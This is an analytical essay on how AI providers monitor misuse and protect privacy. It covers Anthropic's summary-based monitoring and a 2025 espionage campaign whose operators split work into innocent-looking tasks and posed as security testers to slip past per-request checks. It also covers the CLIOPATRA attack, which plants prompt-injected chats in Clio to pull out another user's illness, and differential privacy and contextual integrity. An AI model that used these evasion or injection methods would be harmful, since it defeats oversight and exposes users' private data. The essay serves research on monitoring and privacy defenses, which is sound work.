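This design keeps numbers about everybody's requests but keeps text from only a few people. It would be hard to combine with the systems that return only a signal, at least across customers, because each customer's text may be stored separately.

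### Layered summaries of computer use

Anthropic has used summaries as its record of past activity for the feature that lets Claude operate a computer. At launch, it faced requests that it couldn't sensibly judge one at a time. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website could be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that reduces the request to a score can't distinguish the two.

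Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe Anthropic's solution in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. A model first condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a summary of a few hundred tokens that records what the user wanted, any effect in the real world, and details such as the language. Hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, fit into a single prompt, so a model can read them together and report on the overall pattern. The report sorts possible harms into tiers and cites the interactions that best illustrate them. A reviewer who finds the report worrying reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others before acting.

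Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the first-stage summaries with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether harm was involved. The model also had instructions to flag obvious harms missing from its list, and it flagged one such harm, attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Apart from its own testers' activity, the worst misuse Anthropic found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

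Sumers and colleagues say the summaries were highly reliable guides to how people used the feature, but they don't report how much misuse the summaries caught that ordinary classifiers missed. The spam network found using Clio is similar evidence that patterns across summaries can expose abuse, but it doesn't provide a detection rate either.

Reviewers still need the original text to confirm a report, so it has to be kept at least until the review. Anthropic applies the same access rules to the summaries as to the original text, which is sensible because a page describing everything someone did with Claude for a month could be more useful to someone snooping than the raw logs.

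### The espionage campaign of 2025

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known real case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins and believes the Chinese state sponsored the group.

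The operators broke the work into tasks that each looked legitimate on their own, and told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms testing defenses. A monitor that judged each task separately would have had little evidence of misuse. According to Anthropic, the "sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". Over the next ten days, its investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they found them, and notified victims and the authorities.

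Anthropic's account supports the claim that some attacks show up only over many requests, but it doesn't establish what sort of record the detector needed. Anthropic doesn't say whether the trigger was a rise in suspicion scores, the number of requests or something in the text. Some of its later analysis relied on metadata, using the pace, volume and pattern of activity to estimate that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second. Legitimate coding agents can also send requests faster than a person could type, so speed alone probably could not have identified the attack.

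Investigation is a stronger reason to keep text. In the Russian operation against hotel Wi-Fi, for example, Anthropic could not have used a score to identify which victims to warn. The suspect account's text would have been enough, though, and a provider can preserve that once it has a reason to investigate.

The case also does not establish how far back the record must go. The steps Anthropic describes took hours, such as one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness and two to six to extract a database. However, Claude kept track of the work across sessions lasting several days. Anthropic does not say how long the group had been active before detection or how far back its own logs went. It caught the campaign about nine months before it introduced the 30-day rule for Covered Models.

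### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured how much detection falls when a provider keeps text for 30 days, seven days or not at all. The experiments above count history in messages, prompts or similar requests, and none varies the number of days. Anthropic explains its rule without giving a figure for what a shorter period would miss. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic employee, wrote that unusual activity is easier to detect over "hours or days of behaviour", according to The Stack. That would suggest a window well short of a month.

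In the running-score example, how long the provider must keep requests depends on how quickly the abuser sends them. If an abuser sends one suspicious request every three days, a 30-day store holds ten of them, enough to put the chance of abuse at 37%. A seven-day store holds two or three, which puts the chance at no more than 0.03%. If the abuser sends all ten in an afternoon, a one-day store works as well as a 30-day one. With a running score, the provider can add up the evidence over the whole month at either pace, even if it deletes the text every evening.

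Providers could measure how much history their detectors need by rerunning them on accounts with confirmed misuse, with the history cut to 30 days, seven days and none. They could publish the share caught, the delay and the number of false alarms without revealing how the detectors work. The results would still be biased, because a company that deletes text after 30 days is less likely to have found the campaigns that needed a longer history to detect.

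Sun and colleagues tested several kinds of record, including word fragments, embeddings and a running summary. None worked well, but the service in their setting could not reliably connect an attacker's requests. For accounts that a provider can connect, there seems to be no published test of a score, a summary and the full text on the same traffic. Without one, it is unclear whether a provider needs the full text of every request or whether a score would be enough.

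## Whether grouped summaries give individuals away

A grouped summary protects people only if readers cannot trace it back to an individual in the group. Anthropic's 2024 tests of Clio suggested that they could not, but those tests did not include chats written to break the system. In 2026, researchers showed that an attacker who plants chats in such a system can sometimes make it reveal another user's illness.

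### Planted chats

*CLIOPATRA*, a study due to appear at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, exploits Clio's rule against releasing small groups. Imagine that the minimum is 50, and that an attacker wants to know which illness a colleague has discussed with Claude. The attacker already knows the colleague's age and sex, and that he has a persistent cough. The attack then works in outline like this:

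1. The attacker sends 49 chats about a man of that age with that symptom. Clio puts these similar chats in one group, and the colleague's chat may join them.
2. The planted chats also contain text that the models inside Clio mistake for instructions, a weakness that engineers call prompt injection. This text pushes the model that describes the group to mention medical history.
3. The attacker reads the finished descriptions. If the colleague's chat landed elsewhere, the planted group has 49 members and Clio drops it. If his chat joined, the group reaches 50 and Clio releases a description that may name his illness.

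An attacker who finds no such group knows the attack has failed and doesn't have to guess, so the successful cases are unusually reliable.

The researchers attacked a local copy of Clio, which they built from Anthropic's published description. They wrote 100 synthetic medical chats based on invented patient records covering 47 diseases, and mixed them with 1,000 real chats from the public WildChat collection. The attacker knew the list of diseases and each target's age, gender and one of their symptoms.

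The researchers report that an attacker could extract medical histories from up to 65% of target chats, and that nearly 100% of the diseases the attacker named were correct. The 65% rate comes from a copy of Clio running on Qwen, a family of open models. The rate was much lower with Claude, which Anthropic uses to run Clio.

| Models running the copy of Clio | Diseases extracted, one symptom known | Diseases extracted, five symptoms known |
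|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 65% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 | 19% | 37% |
| LLaMA 3 | 20% | 23% |
| Claude | 17% | 26% |

Only one answer in the table was wrong, and it was Qwen's. The paper also reports a 39% success rate for Claude, but that attacker guessed whenever the planted group did not appear. Guesses based only on age, gender and one symptom were right 22% of the time.

The attack weakens as Clio analyzes more chats, because another group is more likely to contain a closer match for the target's chat. With Claude and five known symptoms, the attacker extracted the disease from 26% of target chats in a run of 1,000 chats, 8% in a run of 10,000 and 2% in a run of 100,000. Anthropic's research partners studied about 250,000 chats each, so the rate at that size would probably be lower still. But 2% of a large number of patients is many people, and the attacker would know which answers to trust.

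Two of Clio's protections performed badly. Claude left the disease in 49 of the 100 first-stage summaries, although Clio's instructions tell it to omit identifying information. Those instructions give names, places and phone numbers as examples, so they could reasonably be read as allowing an illness. But naming an illness counts as a leak even without a name attached, because Anthropic has since included inferring that a particular person has a serious medical condition in its list of privacy harms.

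The final privacy check did no better. Across the four model families, the attacker confidently extracted a disease from 163 group descriptions, and the checking model rated none of them low enough for Clio to remove. It gave more than half of them the top score, often because it detected only common details and no names. But someone who knows the colleague can recognize him by combining those details. Anthropic's test of the checking model had not included descriptions designed to get past it.

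The weakness also appears outside medicine. In a smaller test with Claude, the researchers recovered secret software keys from 56 of 100 coding requests. Each request told the assistant to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made the key more likely to appear in Clio's summary.

### Would it work on Anthropic's own system?

When Anthropic published the results of its pilot with outside researchers in August 2026, it said an attack using planted chats was possible, but "so difficult that it is far out of proportion to the reward". Anthropic announces the dates a study covers only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant chats. The planted chats would then have to be picked in the random sample, form a tight enough group, and get past automated and human review.

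Random sampling is the best of these defenses. If a study draws one chat in every hundred, the target's chat has a 1% chance of being included, however many chats the attacker plants. With the 2% success rate at 100,000 chats, the attacker has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of succeeding against any particular person.

An attacker could compensate for sampling by planting more chats, but that makes the target's summary less likely to be read. The model that describes a group reads only 50 of its summaries, so a target among 1,000 planted chats has about a 5% chance of being read. When the researchers planted 1,000 chats among 100,000 real ones, 9% of targets ended up in the planted group. Multiplying the two figures gives a success rate below half a percent.

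The review stage is a weaker defense. The automated check missed every leak, and the researchers also built a stealthier attack whose group descriptions read like ordinary writing requests. With Claude, the stealthier attack worked almost as often as the plain version (25% against 26%), and only about 15% of its descriptions contained the target's age, gender or symptoms. A human reviewer might still find the descriptions odd, which counting identifiers doesn't test.

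Anthropic also commissioned an audit from the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. It gave the lab the groups it planned to publish, a statement of the risks it wanted to guard against and $1,000 in Claude credits. In two weeks, the lab identified no users, but it connected one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description had kept some of the tool's distinctive wording.

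The audit assumed an attacker who works only from what Anthropic publishes. The lab received finished groups, so it could not plant chats while a study was collecting them. *CLIOPATRA* tests an attacker who can plant chats, but on a copy of the system that lacks Anthropic's sampling and human review. Neither result refutes the other. A better test would let outside researchers plant chats during a real study and try to expose accounts they had set up themselves.

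Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a group. This would also help against planted chats, though an attacker could respond by opening more accounts. If the minimum rose to 500 and the model that describes each group still read 50 summaries, it would read the target's summary a tenth of the time.

These attacks matter only for results that leave the safety team, since authorized staff who use the enforcement version of Clio can already open the chats. Damien Desfontaines, a privacy consultant writing as Ted in *Research highlight*, noted that Clio might not need a formal guarantee while Anthropic kept its results to itself. That reassurance weakened in August, when Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) announced the public release of the groups from all three outside studies.

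Some of Clio's critics have a stake in alternatives to it. Peter Kairouz of Google Research co-wrote both *CLIOPATRA* and the paper on Urania, Google's rival system, and Google competes with Anthropic. Desfontaines advises organizations on private data analysis and helped develop a method that Urania uses. These ties are a reason to look closely at choices such as leading with the Qwen result, but they don't invalidate the experiments, which other researchers can rerun with the published code. The *CLIOPATRA* researchers also warn that ATLAS, another Google system for studying chats, is probably vulnerable, though they did not attack it.

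### Leaks without an attacker

A summary that quotes what people wrote can expose someone even without an attacker. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) measured this by planting recognizable strings, such as invented email addresses, in about 60% of 3,000 synthetic chats. A program sorted the chats into 54 groups and described each group by quoting examples from it.

Of the 52 groups that contained a planted string, 50 (96%) had descriptions that repeated at least one. But the descriptions repeated only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings (2.8%), because each quoted very few chats. A system like this leaks someone's details in almost every group, though the risk to any one person is fairly small.

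Mehta then published only groups with at least 25 chats and removed text that matched patterns for email addresses, phone numbers and similar details. No planted string appeared in the results, but the patterns covered those strings, so such a leak was very unlikely. The patterns would miss a description such as "a dentist in a small town who is suing her brother". The protection also reduced the published groups from 54 to 32, and a safety team might have wanted to see the other 22.

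Clio doesn't quote chats, so these rates don't apply to it. But its numbers can leak information in a subtler way. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a group of 100 chats show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration. A reader can work out that the remaining chat shows high frustration, even though Clio withheld that figure for being too small. Anthropic considers this a harm only when it helps expose an identifiable person, group or organization.

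### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change what a system publishes, whatever the attacker knows or plants. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use the standard definition:

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

M is the whole analysis, including the random noise it adds. D and D′ are two collections of chats, identical except for one conversation that only one of them contains. E is any outcome an observer might care about, such as a report that mentions lung disease. The inequality must hold for every possible E, and also with D and D′ swapped, so adding or removing one conversation cannot change the chance of any outcome by much.

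In differential privacy, the parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much including someone's conversation can change the chance of any outcome. At ε = 0.1, an outcome that had a 10% chance without the conversation has at most about an 11% chance with it. At ε = 1, the limit is 27%. At ε = 5, the multiplier e^ε is 148, so a 10% chance could become a near certainty. The other parameter, δ (delta), allows for rare failures and is often around one in 100,000.

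Privacy loss also adds up. If an analyst runs two analyses on the same chats, each with ε = 1, the combined guarantee is ε = 2.

### How Urania works and what it loses

Urania divides its privacy budget among several steps. It groups the chats with a version of k-means that adds noise to the group centers, since an unusual chat could otherwise pull a center toward itself. It also adds noise to the size of each group before deciding which groups are large enough to keep. An attacker with 49 planted chats therefore can't be sure that a group's appearance means the target has joined it.

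A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled chat from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords in each group, adds noise to every count, and passes only the top keywords to the model that writes the description. At the strictest setting that Liu and colleagues tested, the noise typically shifts a count by about seven. If ninety fraudulent rental advertisements all produced the keyword "deposit", it would still be passed on, but a keyword from two or three chats would be indistinguishable from noise. Instructions hidden in a planted chat never reach the model that writes the description, and at this stage the chat can raise at most five counts by one each.

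To measure how much this reduces topic coverage, Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified, non-private version of Clio on the same public chats and checked how many topics in the non-private summaries also appeared in Urania's. Each total below is the sum of the privacy budgets for the centers, group sizes, keyword counts and keyword list.

| Total ε | Multiplier e^ε | Share of topics that Urania kept |
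|---|---|---|
| No privacy | None | 91% |
| 17 | 24 million | 72% |
| 14 | 1.2 million | 46% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 27% |
| 5 | 148 | 8% |

Urania lost almost everything at ε = 5, yet that setting still allows one conversation to make an outcome up to 148 times as likely. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the loosest setting to 300 at the strictest.

The surviving descriptions were also vaguer. For example, when a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the non-private system filed the chat under Russian language support, while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", probably because "Russian" was not on the keyword list. When a model compared the two systems' summaries, it preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. That is weak evidence of quality, because a model that scored the summaries separately gave both systems less than 1.4 out of 5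 on average.

Urania does better with far more data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used it to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating and editing images, and found roughly 800 groups, such as requests to put people in sports jerseys, with a total ε of at most 0.04. At that level, one conversation can raise the probability of any outcome by only about 4%.

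Group size and random sampling probably explain the difference. The groups averaged more than 2,000 conversations, so noise that would swamp a group of 50 hardly mattered. The conversations were also a random sample, which strengthens the privacy guarantee because most people's chats are never in it. For example, an analysis with ε = 1 on a random 1% of chats gives everyone in the full collection a guarantee of about ε = 0.017.

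*CLIOPATRA* also tests its attack on Urania, using the list of possible diseases as Urania's keywords, which is the worst case for privacy. With Claude, the diseases the attacker named were correct 48% of the time at ε = 25 and 65% at ε = 50, compared with 100% against Clio. Because of the added noise, Urania sometimes named a disease that nobody in the group had mentioned, and the attacker couldn't tell these cases from real ones.

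This protection came from a setting with almost no formal guarantee, since e^25 is about 72 billion. Real attacks usually fall well short of the worst case the formula allows. But Knop and Liu go too far when they write that Urania makes it impossible for the model to reveal sensitive data, because the strength of the guarantee depends entirely on ε. With Qwen and ε = 50, every disease the attacker named was correct.

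### Hiding patients and hiding abusers

Differential privacy protects a patient and a criminal equally. If a safety report falsely flags a pattern 1% of the time when no abuser is present, and ε is 1 for each account, adding one abuser can raise the chance of a flag to at most about 2.7%, plus the tiny allowance δ. A safety team could not act on such a report, because the abuser's presence barely changes it.

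Several accounts acting together get less protection, because their effects on the report add up. The table compares the highest chance of detection the formula permits with the chance a simple counter would achieve. The counter adds noise to the number of accounts showing a known pattern and raises a flag when the result exceeds 3.9. This assumes that no innocent account shows the pattern.

| Abusive accounts | Highest chance of a flag at ε = 1 | Chance with the simple counter |
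|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 55% | 54% |
| 5 | 99% | 83% |

With five accounts, the limit is so loose that it no longer prevents detection. The counter would catch them about five times in six.

But someone has told the counter which pattern to look for, and a system that has to discover a new pattern needs many more chats. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) explain in *SHIP* that private methods for discovering categories can miss rare ones, because a category's noisy count must pass a threshold before the system may reveal that the category exists. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 and δ is one in a million, their formula sets the threshold at about 49 chats. Their system, also from Google, partly avoids this by having a model suggest further categories from general knowledge. A safety team could likewise add "rental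 deposit fraud" to the list before anyone tried it, but could not add a fraud that nobody had thought of.

Repeated monitoring makes the conflict worse. A safety team wants a report every day, and 30 daily reports with ε = 1 could bring the total privacy loss for an account active all month to ε = 30. To keep the monthly total at 1, the team would have to run each report at ε = 1/30. The counter would then need 30 times as much noise, and its threshold would rise from about 4 accounts to about 117. Liu and colleagues leave analyzing a continuing stream of new chats to future work.

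### What counts as one person's data

An ε is hard to interpret unless the provider says whether it covers one conversation or all of a user's conversations. Knop and Liu describe Urania's ε as a limit on any single user's influence, but the proof in the Urania paper covers only the addition or removal of a single conversation. A patient who discusses an illness in five chats therefore has much weaker protection than one who mentions it in one. The weaker protection also makes an abuser with five chats easier to find, within the limits the table gives for five accounts.

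*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) shows how to protect a whole user. The system adds up everything a user contributes, reduces the total to a fixed maximum if it is too large, and then adds noise. Even a person with a thousand chats can affect the report no more than the maximum allows. Lagzdin and Ramage say that Google's system for its Recorder app also protects whole users. Most people would expect a privacy guarantee to do this, but protecting whole users also hides a single abuser who sends a thousand requests.

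Even a guarantee for each user normally counts each account as a separate user, because a provider may not know that one person runs several. The rental fraudster with 45 accounts would count as 45 users, so the report could reveal him. If the provider linked the accounts through a payment card and treated them as one person, the guarantee would hide him again, but doing so would make little sense because the provider could then investigate him directly.

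The strong guarantee in the Gemini study applies to each conversation, so it would hide small frauds better than large ones. At ε = 0.04, ninety fraudulent advertisements could raise the chance of an alarm from 1% to at most about 37%. A fraud of that size might well go unnoticed, while one with several hundred conversations could stand out.

A report that reveals a fraud still can't identify the accounts behind it. A ban based on the report alone would depend heavily on the banned account's own data, which the formula does not allow. To find the accounts, investigators would have to return to the stored chats or to scores linked to each account. The guarantee covers only the published report, and the provider still holds everything the report came from.

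Within these limits, a differentially private report could reveal a spam network with thousands of chats, a jailbreak spreading across many accounts, a rise in a known type of scam, or a classifier that keeps flagging harmless résumés. It would be a poor way to find the first few accounts involved in a new fraud, and it could not reliably reveal the man looking for his former partner. Differential privacy could not usefully protect a classifier's score for his chat, because that score has to depend on what one person wrote.

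## Which uses of a conversation fit the setting it was written in

Under contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whether a use of information is acceptable depends on the setting in which someone shared it. This explains why a user may accept software that scans a message for malware but object when a contractor reads the same message to label training examples. Differential privacy can hide one patient in a report on thousands of chats, but it can't determine whether the provider should have used that patient's chat at all.

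In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) set out to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public, such as closed-circuit television and store loyalty cards. Older theories of privacy struggled to do so because information that anyone could see did not seem private. Nissenbaum argued that every area of life, including life in public, has norms about information. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, Zimmer (2005) gives the medical example that it is appropriate for patients to tell a doctor about their physical condition but not about their salary.

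### The theory and its test

In the book *Privacy in Context* (2010), which Internet2, a US university networking consortium, excerpts on its site, Nissenbaum describes each flow of information by five features. When a patient describes symptoms to a doctor, they are:

- the sender (the patient)
- the recipient (the doctor)
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about (again the patient)
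- the type of information (symptoms)
- the condition under which it passes (the doctor will keep it confidential)

Nissenbaum calls the condition a transmission principle. Other transmission principles are consent, need, payment and legal compulsion. If the doctor repeats the symptoms to the patient's employer, the subject and the type of information stay the same, but the sender, recipient and condition change, and most people would call it a betrayal.

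Nissenbaum (2019) argues in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* that privacy is different from secrecy because it allows any appropriate flow of information, including flows that security requires. On this theory, monitoring for misuse is not in itself a breach of privacy.

Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* breaks the test into steps. An analyst identifies the setting, describes the flow of information by its five features and compares it with the setting's norms. If the flow conforms, the analysis ends. If it breaks a norm, or if no norm covers it, the analyst has to evaluate it further.

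This evaluation favors established norms by default, because Nissenbaum presumes that they reflect a compromise society has already reached among competing interests. A new practice can still be justified if it better serves the interests of the people it affects, ethical and political values such as autonomy and fairness, and the purposes of the setting. Doctors, for example, must report certain diseases to public health officials. Nissenbaum accepts this exception to confidentiality because it serves the aims of healthcare, not merely because other people's interests outweigh the patient's.

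### A nurse's question

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller would kill a frail patient who weighs 45 kilograms. She has seen a prescription that looks too high and wants to know how urgent the problem is. Someone planning a murder or a suicide could ask the same question.

| Use of the question | Sender | Recipient | Subject | Type of information | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
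| Answering it | Nurse | Chatbot | Patient and nurse | Clinical question | To get an answer |
| Live scanning | Chat service | Provider's classifier | Nurse | The question, which becomes a risk score | Only while the request is in progress |
| 30-day log | Chat service | Provider's safety store | Patient and nurse | Full text, linked to an account | Deletion after 30 days, unless flagged |
| Review by a contractor | Provider | Outside reviewer | Patient and nurse | Full text, perhaps without the account name | Provider's terms |
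| Grouped summary | Provider | Analysts or the public | Many users together | A line such as "check safe limits for hospital drugs" | Minimum group size |
| Signal from sealed storage | Monitoring software | Hospital's security team, the provider or both | Nurse or hospital account | A label such as "self-harm, high severity" | The text stays in storage |
| Police request | Provider | Police | Nurse, as a suspect | Text and account details | A warrant |

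Live scanning fits the original setting best. A pharmacist who took the same question by phone would also consider whether to worry about the caller, and few people would call that an intrusion. A lasting risk score is harder to accept. Nissenbaum argues that when a company infers something new from data it already holds, the norms for the original data don't automatically cover the inference. Her example is the retailer Target, which used shopping records to infer which customers were pregnant. Similarly, a nurse who accepts the scan hasn't agreed to a lasting record that marks her as a possible poisoner.

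The 30-day log turns a passing exchange into a record, even though the words are the same and stay inside the same company. Nissenbaum thinks that ten people each glimpsing a shopping cart differs for privacy from one party recording and storing its contents, even though the contents are identical. The provider therefore has to justify the log. It could argue that someone planning a poisoning might spread the questions over weeks, which is a good reason to keep some information, though not necessarily the full text.

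A contractor who reviews the chat is a stranger with no part in the nurse's work. If a classifier has flagged her question and the contractor reads the rest of the chat to clear her, the reading serves her interests and the patient's. If the contractor is labeling examples to improve the product, the reading serves neither of them, even though the sender, recipient, subject and type of information are the same. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add the recipient's use of the information as a sixth feature, and she wrote in 2019 that she was increasingly persuaded. Until she adds it, an analyst has to write the use into the condition, for example "only to decide whether the nurse is dangerous".

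A grouped summary covering nurses at hundreds of hospitals raises almost no objection, because it isn't about anyone in particular. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that a summary could still expose a community without exposing any one member. If a summary were published showing that staff at one named hospital were asking about lethal doses, every nurse there would fall under suspicion. The objection is also stronger for the version of Clio that Anthropic uses for enforcement, since its results can be traced to a nurse's account.

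The signal from sealed storage may be the worst option for her, even though it looks like the most private. If she used a tool that the hospital runs on Claude, the alert goes to her employer, which can then look up the conversation. A hospital has a legitimate interest in how its nurses handle dangerous drugs, so an alert to the chief pharmacist might fit the norms of her workplace. An alert about suspected self-harm that reaches the computer security team does not fit those norms. The hospital could solve much of this problem by sending health-related alerts to its occupational health service.

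A police request changes the recipient and the purpose, but it can still follow an established norm. Nissenbaum treats the US Fourth Amendment as an example of a transmission principle, since it requires a judge's approval based on probable cause. If a patient died of an overdose and detectives obtained a warrant for the nurse's chats, she would have little ground for complaint under the theory. She would have more ground to object to a reverse search for everyone who had asked about lethal doses, because the police would have no reason to suspect her until they had read her question.

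### When the provider goes to the police first

Providers also report conversations to the authorities without being asked. In September 2026, a woman in Florida wrote to Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic detected the messages and contacted the authorities, and police arrested her on a charge of making written threats. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) uses contextual integrity to analyze such cases as a chain of five stages: the conversation, automated detection, staff review, referral to the police and later use.

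Cheon and colleagues mainly argue that each stage needs its own justification. Even if Anthropic was right to report the messages to prevent a shooting, prosecutors would need a further reason to punish the woman for the words alone. Some threat laws assume that the threat reached another person, and Cheon and colleagues leave open whether text written only to an AI would qualify. They suggest that a judge separately review such a conversation before prosecutors use it in this way.

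The researchers take their criteria largely from the US rules that allow therapists and email companies to break confidentiality. A referral to the police must concern serious harm to life or physical safety, be based on facts in the conversation, follow a human review and include only the information the police need. The company must also publish in advance which facts would lead it to report someone. The danger should normally be imminent and the target identifiable, with narrow exceptions, such as for someone who is clearly acquiring weapons but hasn't named a date. The nurse's question would not qualify because nothing in it expresses an intention to hurt anyone.

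Cheon and colleagues then read 27 public documents from six US companies. Only OpenAI limited referrals to imminent risks to other people, in a safety notice. Its privacy policy still allowed sharing with governments for other purposes, including protecting property. If the policy takes precedence over the notice, no company has limited its referrals to threats to life or safety. None of the companies said it tells users after reporting them.

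### The argument against default archives

Nissenbaum's theory yields an argument against surveillance archives that runs as follows:

1. People write to a chatbot to get an answer, and the norm of that setting is that their text serves only that purpose.
2. A surveillance archive keeps everyone's text by default for later purposes that nobody has fixed.
3. The archive therefore breaks the norm, and the presumption is against it.
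4. To overcome the presumption, it would have to serve people's interests, political values and the purposes of the setting better than deletion does.
5. It does not, because it exposes everyone in order to catch a few and discourages honest people from asking.
6. Providers should therefore not keep such an archive by default.

Nissenbaum requires an analyst to specify all five features of an information flow, because a description that leaves one out is ambiguous. If a provider archives conversations for uses it has not yet chosen, nobody can specify the recipient or the condition for those uses. An open-ended archive therefore can't pass the test, whatever its benefits. A 30-day log that the provider uses only to investigate abuse can be described, so it has a chance of passing.

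The claim about discouraging honest users has some support from studies of reading after the Snowden leaks, but little from studies of chatbots. If the nurse, for example, thinks her question will look bad on a record, she may not ask it, and the patient may get the wrong dose. That would undermine the purpose of the setting as well as harm her own interests.

The premise about the norm is the weakest. Cheon and colleagues start from a similar principle, that a company should use a conversation only to provide responses unless it can justify another use. They say this is their own moral choice, not a norm they observed among users.

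### The comparison with fraud checks at banks

Defenders of monitoring can reply that checking for misuse is a norm of the service. Banks watch card payments for signs of fraud, and customers are usually glad to be asked whether they bought a television in another country. People know that criminals exploit online services too, and AI providers announce their checks in their policies. On this view, a check for misuse fits the setting, so the provider needs no special justification for it.

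This is a good argument for scanning, but not for a general archive. A bank's fraud system mostly examines amounts, places and payees, which the bank already has to record to run the account. It doesn't need a customer's letter explaining why she is sending money to her sister. The closest equivalent for an AI provider would be to check metadata and quickly scan the text.

The comparison also brings in banking practices that chatbot users might not welcome. US banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, and the law forbids them to tell the customer. A provider that relies on the norms of banking has to accept the secret reports along with the helpful text messages. Those norms also developed through decades of legislation and public argument, whereas OpenAI disclosed only in August 2025 that it might pass conversations to the police.

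People can also accept a scan for one purpose and reject it for another. Gmail users tolerated software that scanned their mail for spam, but many objected when Google also scanned it to choose advertisements, a practice Google said in 2017 it would end. Defenders can therefore claim only a narrow norm, that providers may check for misuse with tools that look no further than that purpose requires. This norm supports live scanning and perhaps a short log, but not an archive kept for unspecified purposes.

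### What users expect

Surveys could help decide between these arguments, since both include claims about what users regard as normal. The most direct evidence comes from *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 300 US adults who used ChatGPT. Of the respondents, 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. They ranked these conversations as more sensitive than email but less sensitive than phone calls and text messages.

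Few of the respondents trusted the service to keep their secrets. When asked whether their chats would stay private, they gave an average answer of 40 on a scale where 50 was neutral. But users can doubt that their chats will stay private and still believe that they should, just as a tenant may expect the landlord to snoop without accepting that the landlord is entitled to do it. The low score therefore doesn't show that users have no expectation of privacy for a log to violate.

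Tran and colleagues also showed each person 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations with an outside party. The scenarios varied at random in seven respects, including the recipient, the purpose, the topic and whether the user had agreed. On average, people rated the sharing 37.6 out of 100 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern. Sharing without telling the user lowered the appropriateness score by about 4 points compared with asking in advance, and leaving in identifying details lowered it by 2. Both effects are small compared with the general disapproval.

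The recipient and purpose made no detectable difference. Respondents rated sharing chats with a government agency about as badly as sharing them with a hospital, and they rated fighting terrorism no better than personalizing advertising. This seems to conflict with Nissenbaum's view that people pay attention to all five features, for which she cites two large earlier surveys she ran with Kirsten Martin. Perhaps respondents saw every scenario as a breach, so it hardly mattered to them who received the chats. The published results also give the same figures for two unrelated factors, probably because of a copying error, so small differences deserve caution.

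None of the survey's scenarios had the provider checking its own service for misuse. The sample was also entirely American and overrepresented men, Democrats and graduates. The survey is good evidence that users dislike having their chats shared with outsiders, which counts against review by contractors and broad referral to the police. It doesn't show whether they accept a classifier or a 30-day log. A survey that described those practices plainly would be cheap to run.

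### One chatbot, many settings

The theory depends on knowing which setting a conversation belongs to, which is difficult with chatbots. In the same survey, 53% of users said they used ChatGPT for work, 47% for health advice, 35% for personal finances, 27% for mental health support and 13% for legal guidance. The Florida woman said she had used Claude as a diary, according to a news headline that Cheon and colleagues cite. A diary is private, a doctor keeps notes in confidence, a search engine logs queries, and an employer may inspect an office tool. The nurse's question could plausibly fall under the norms of a hospital, a reference book or her employer's software.

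The products themselves mix these settings. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a study of chatbot memory, cites an analysis of 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about 80 users. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without a request from the user, and the memories of 35% of users included health information. The study treats this as a problem of contextual integrity over time, because something a person mentions in one conversation can resurface in another. A nurse who once asked about her own depression might find months later that it affects the answer to a question about drug doses.

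Providers also have a reason to choose the definition of "context" that suits them. Nissenbaum's *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* discusses the idea after the Obama White House published a Privacy Bill of Rights in 2012. If "context" meant a company's product or business model, almost anything the company routinely did would fit it. Nissenbaum uses the word to mean a part of social life, such as healthcare or education, whose purposes don't depend on any one company.

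One reply to the problem of mixed settings is that an analyst doesn't need an exact precedent. Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that many new practices have no clear forerunner, and that an analyst can map the flow of information and then weigh interests, values and purposes directly. Cheon and colleagues similarly compare AI conversations with counseling, online posts and private messages, and take safeguards from counseling and messages because people rarely write to an AI for an audience. This works, but the conclusion rests more on the analyst's judgment than on any existing norm. Legal critics of Nissenbaum's theory worry that its list of values is so broad that a judge could justify almost any result.

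A provider could instead sort each conversation into a setting and apply the matching norms. But it would have to read the nurse's message before it knew whether those norms allowed it to, and today's models may not be reliable enough to apply them. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) had language models play two people, one with private information and one who wanted it. The models shared the information with people who were entitled to it and needed it, but also with people who were not entitled to it.

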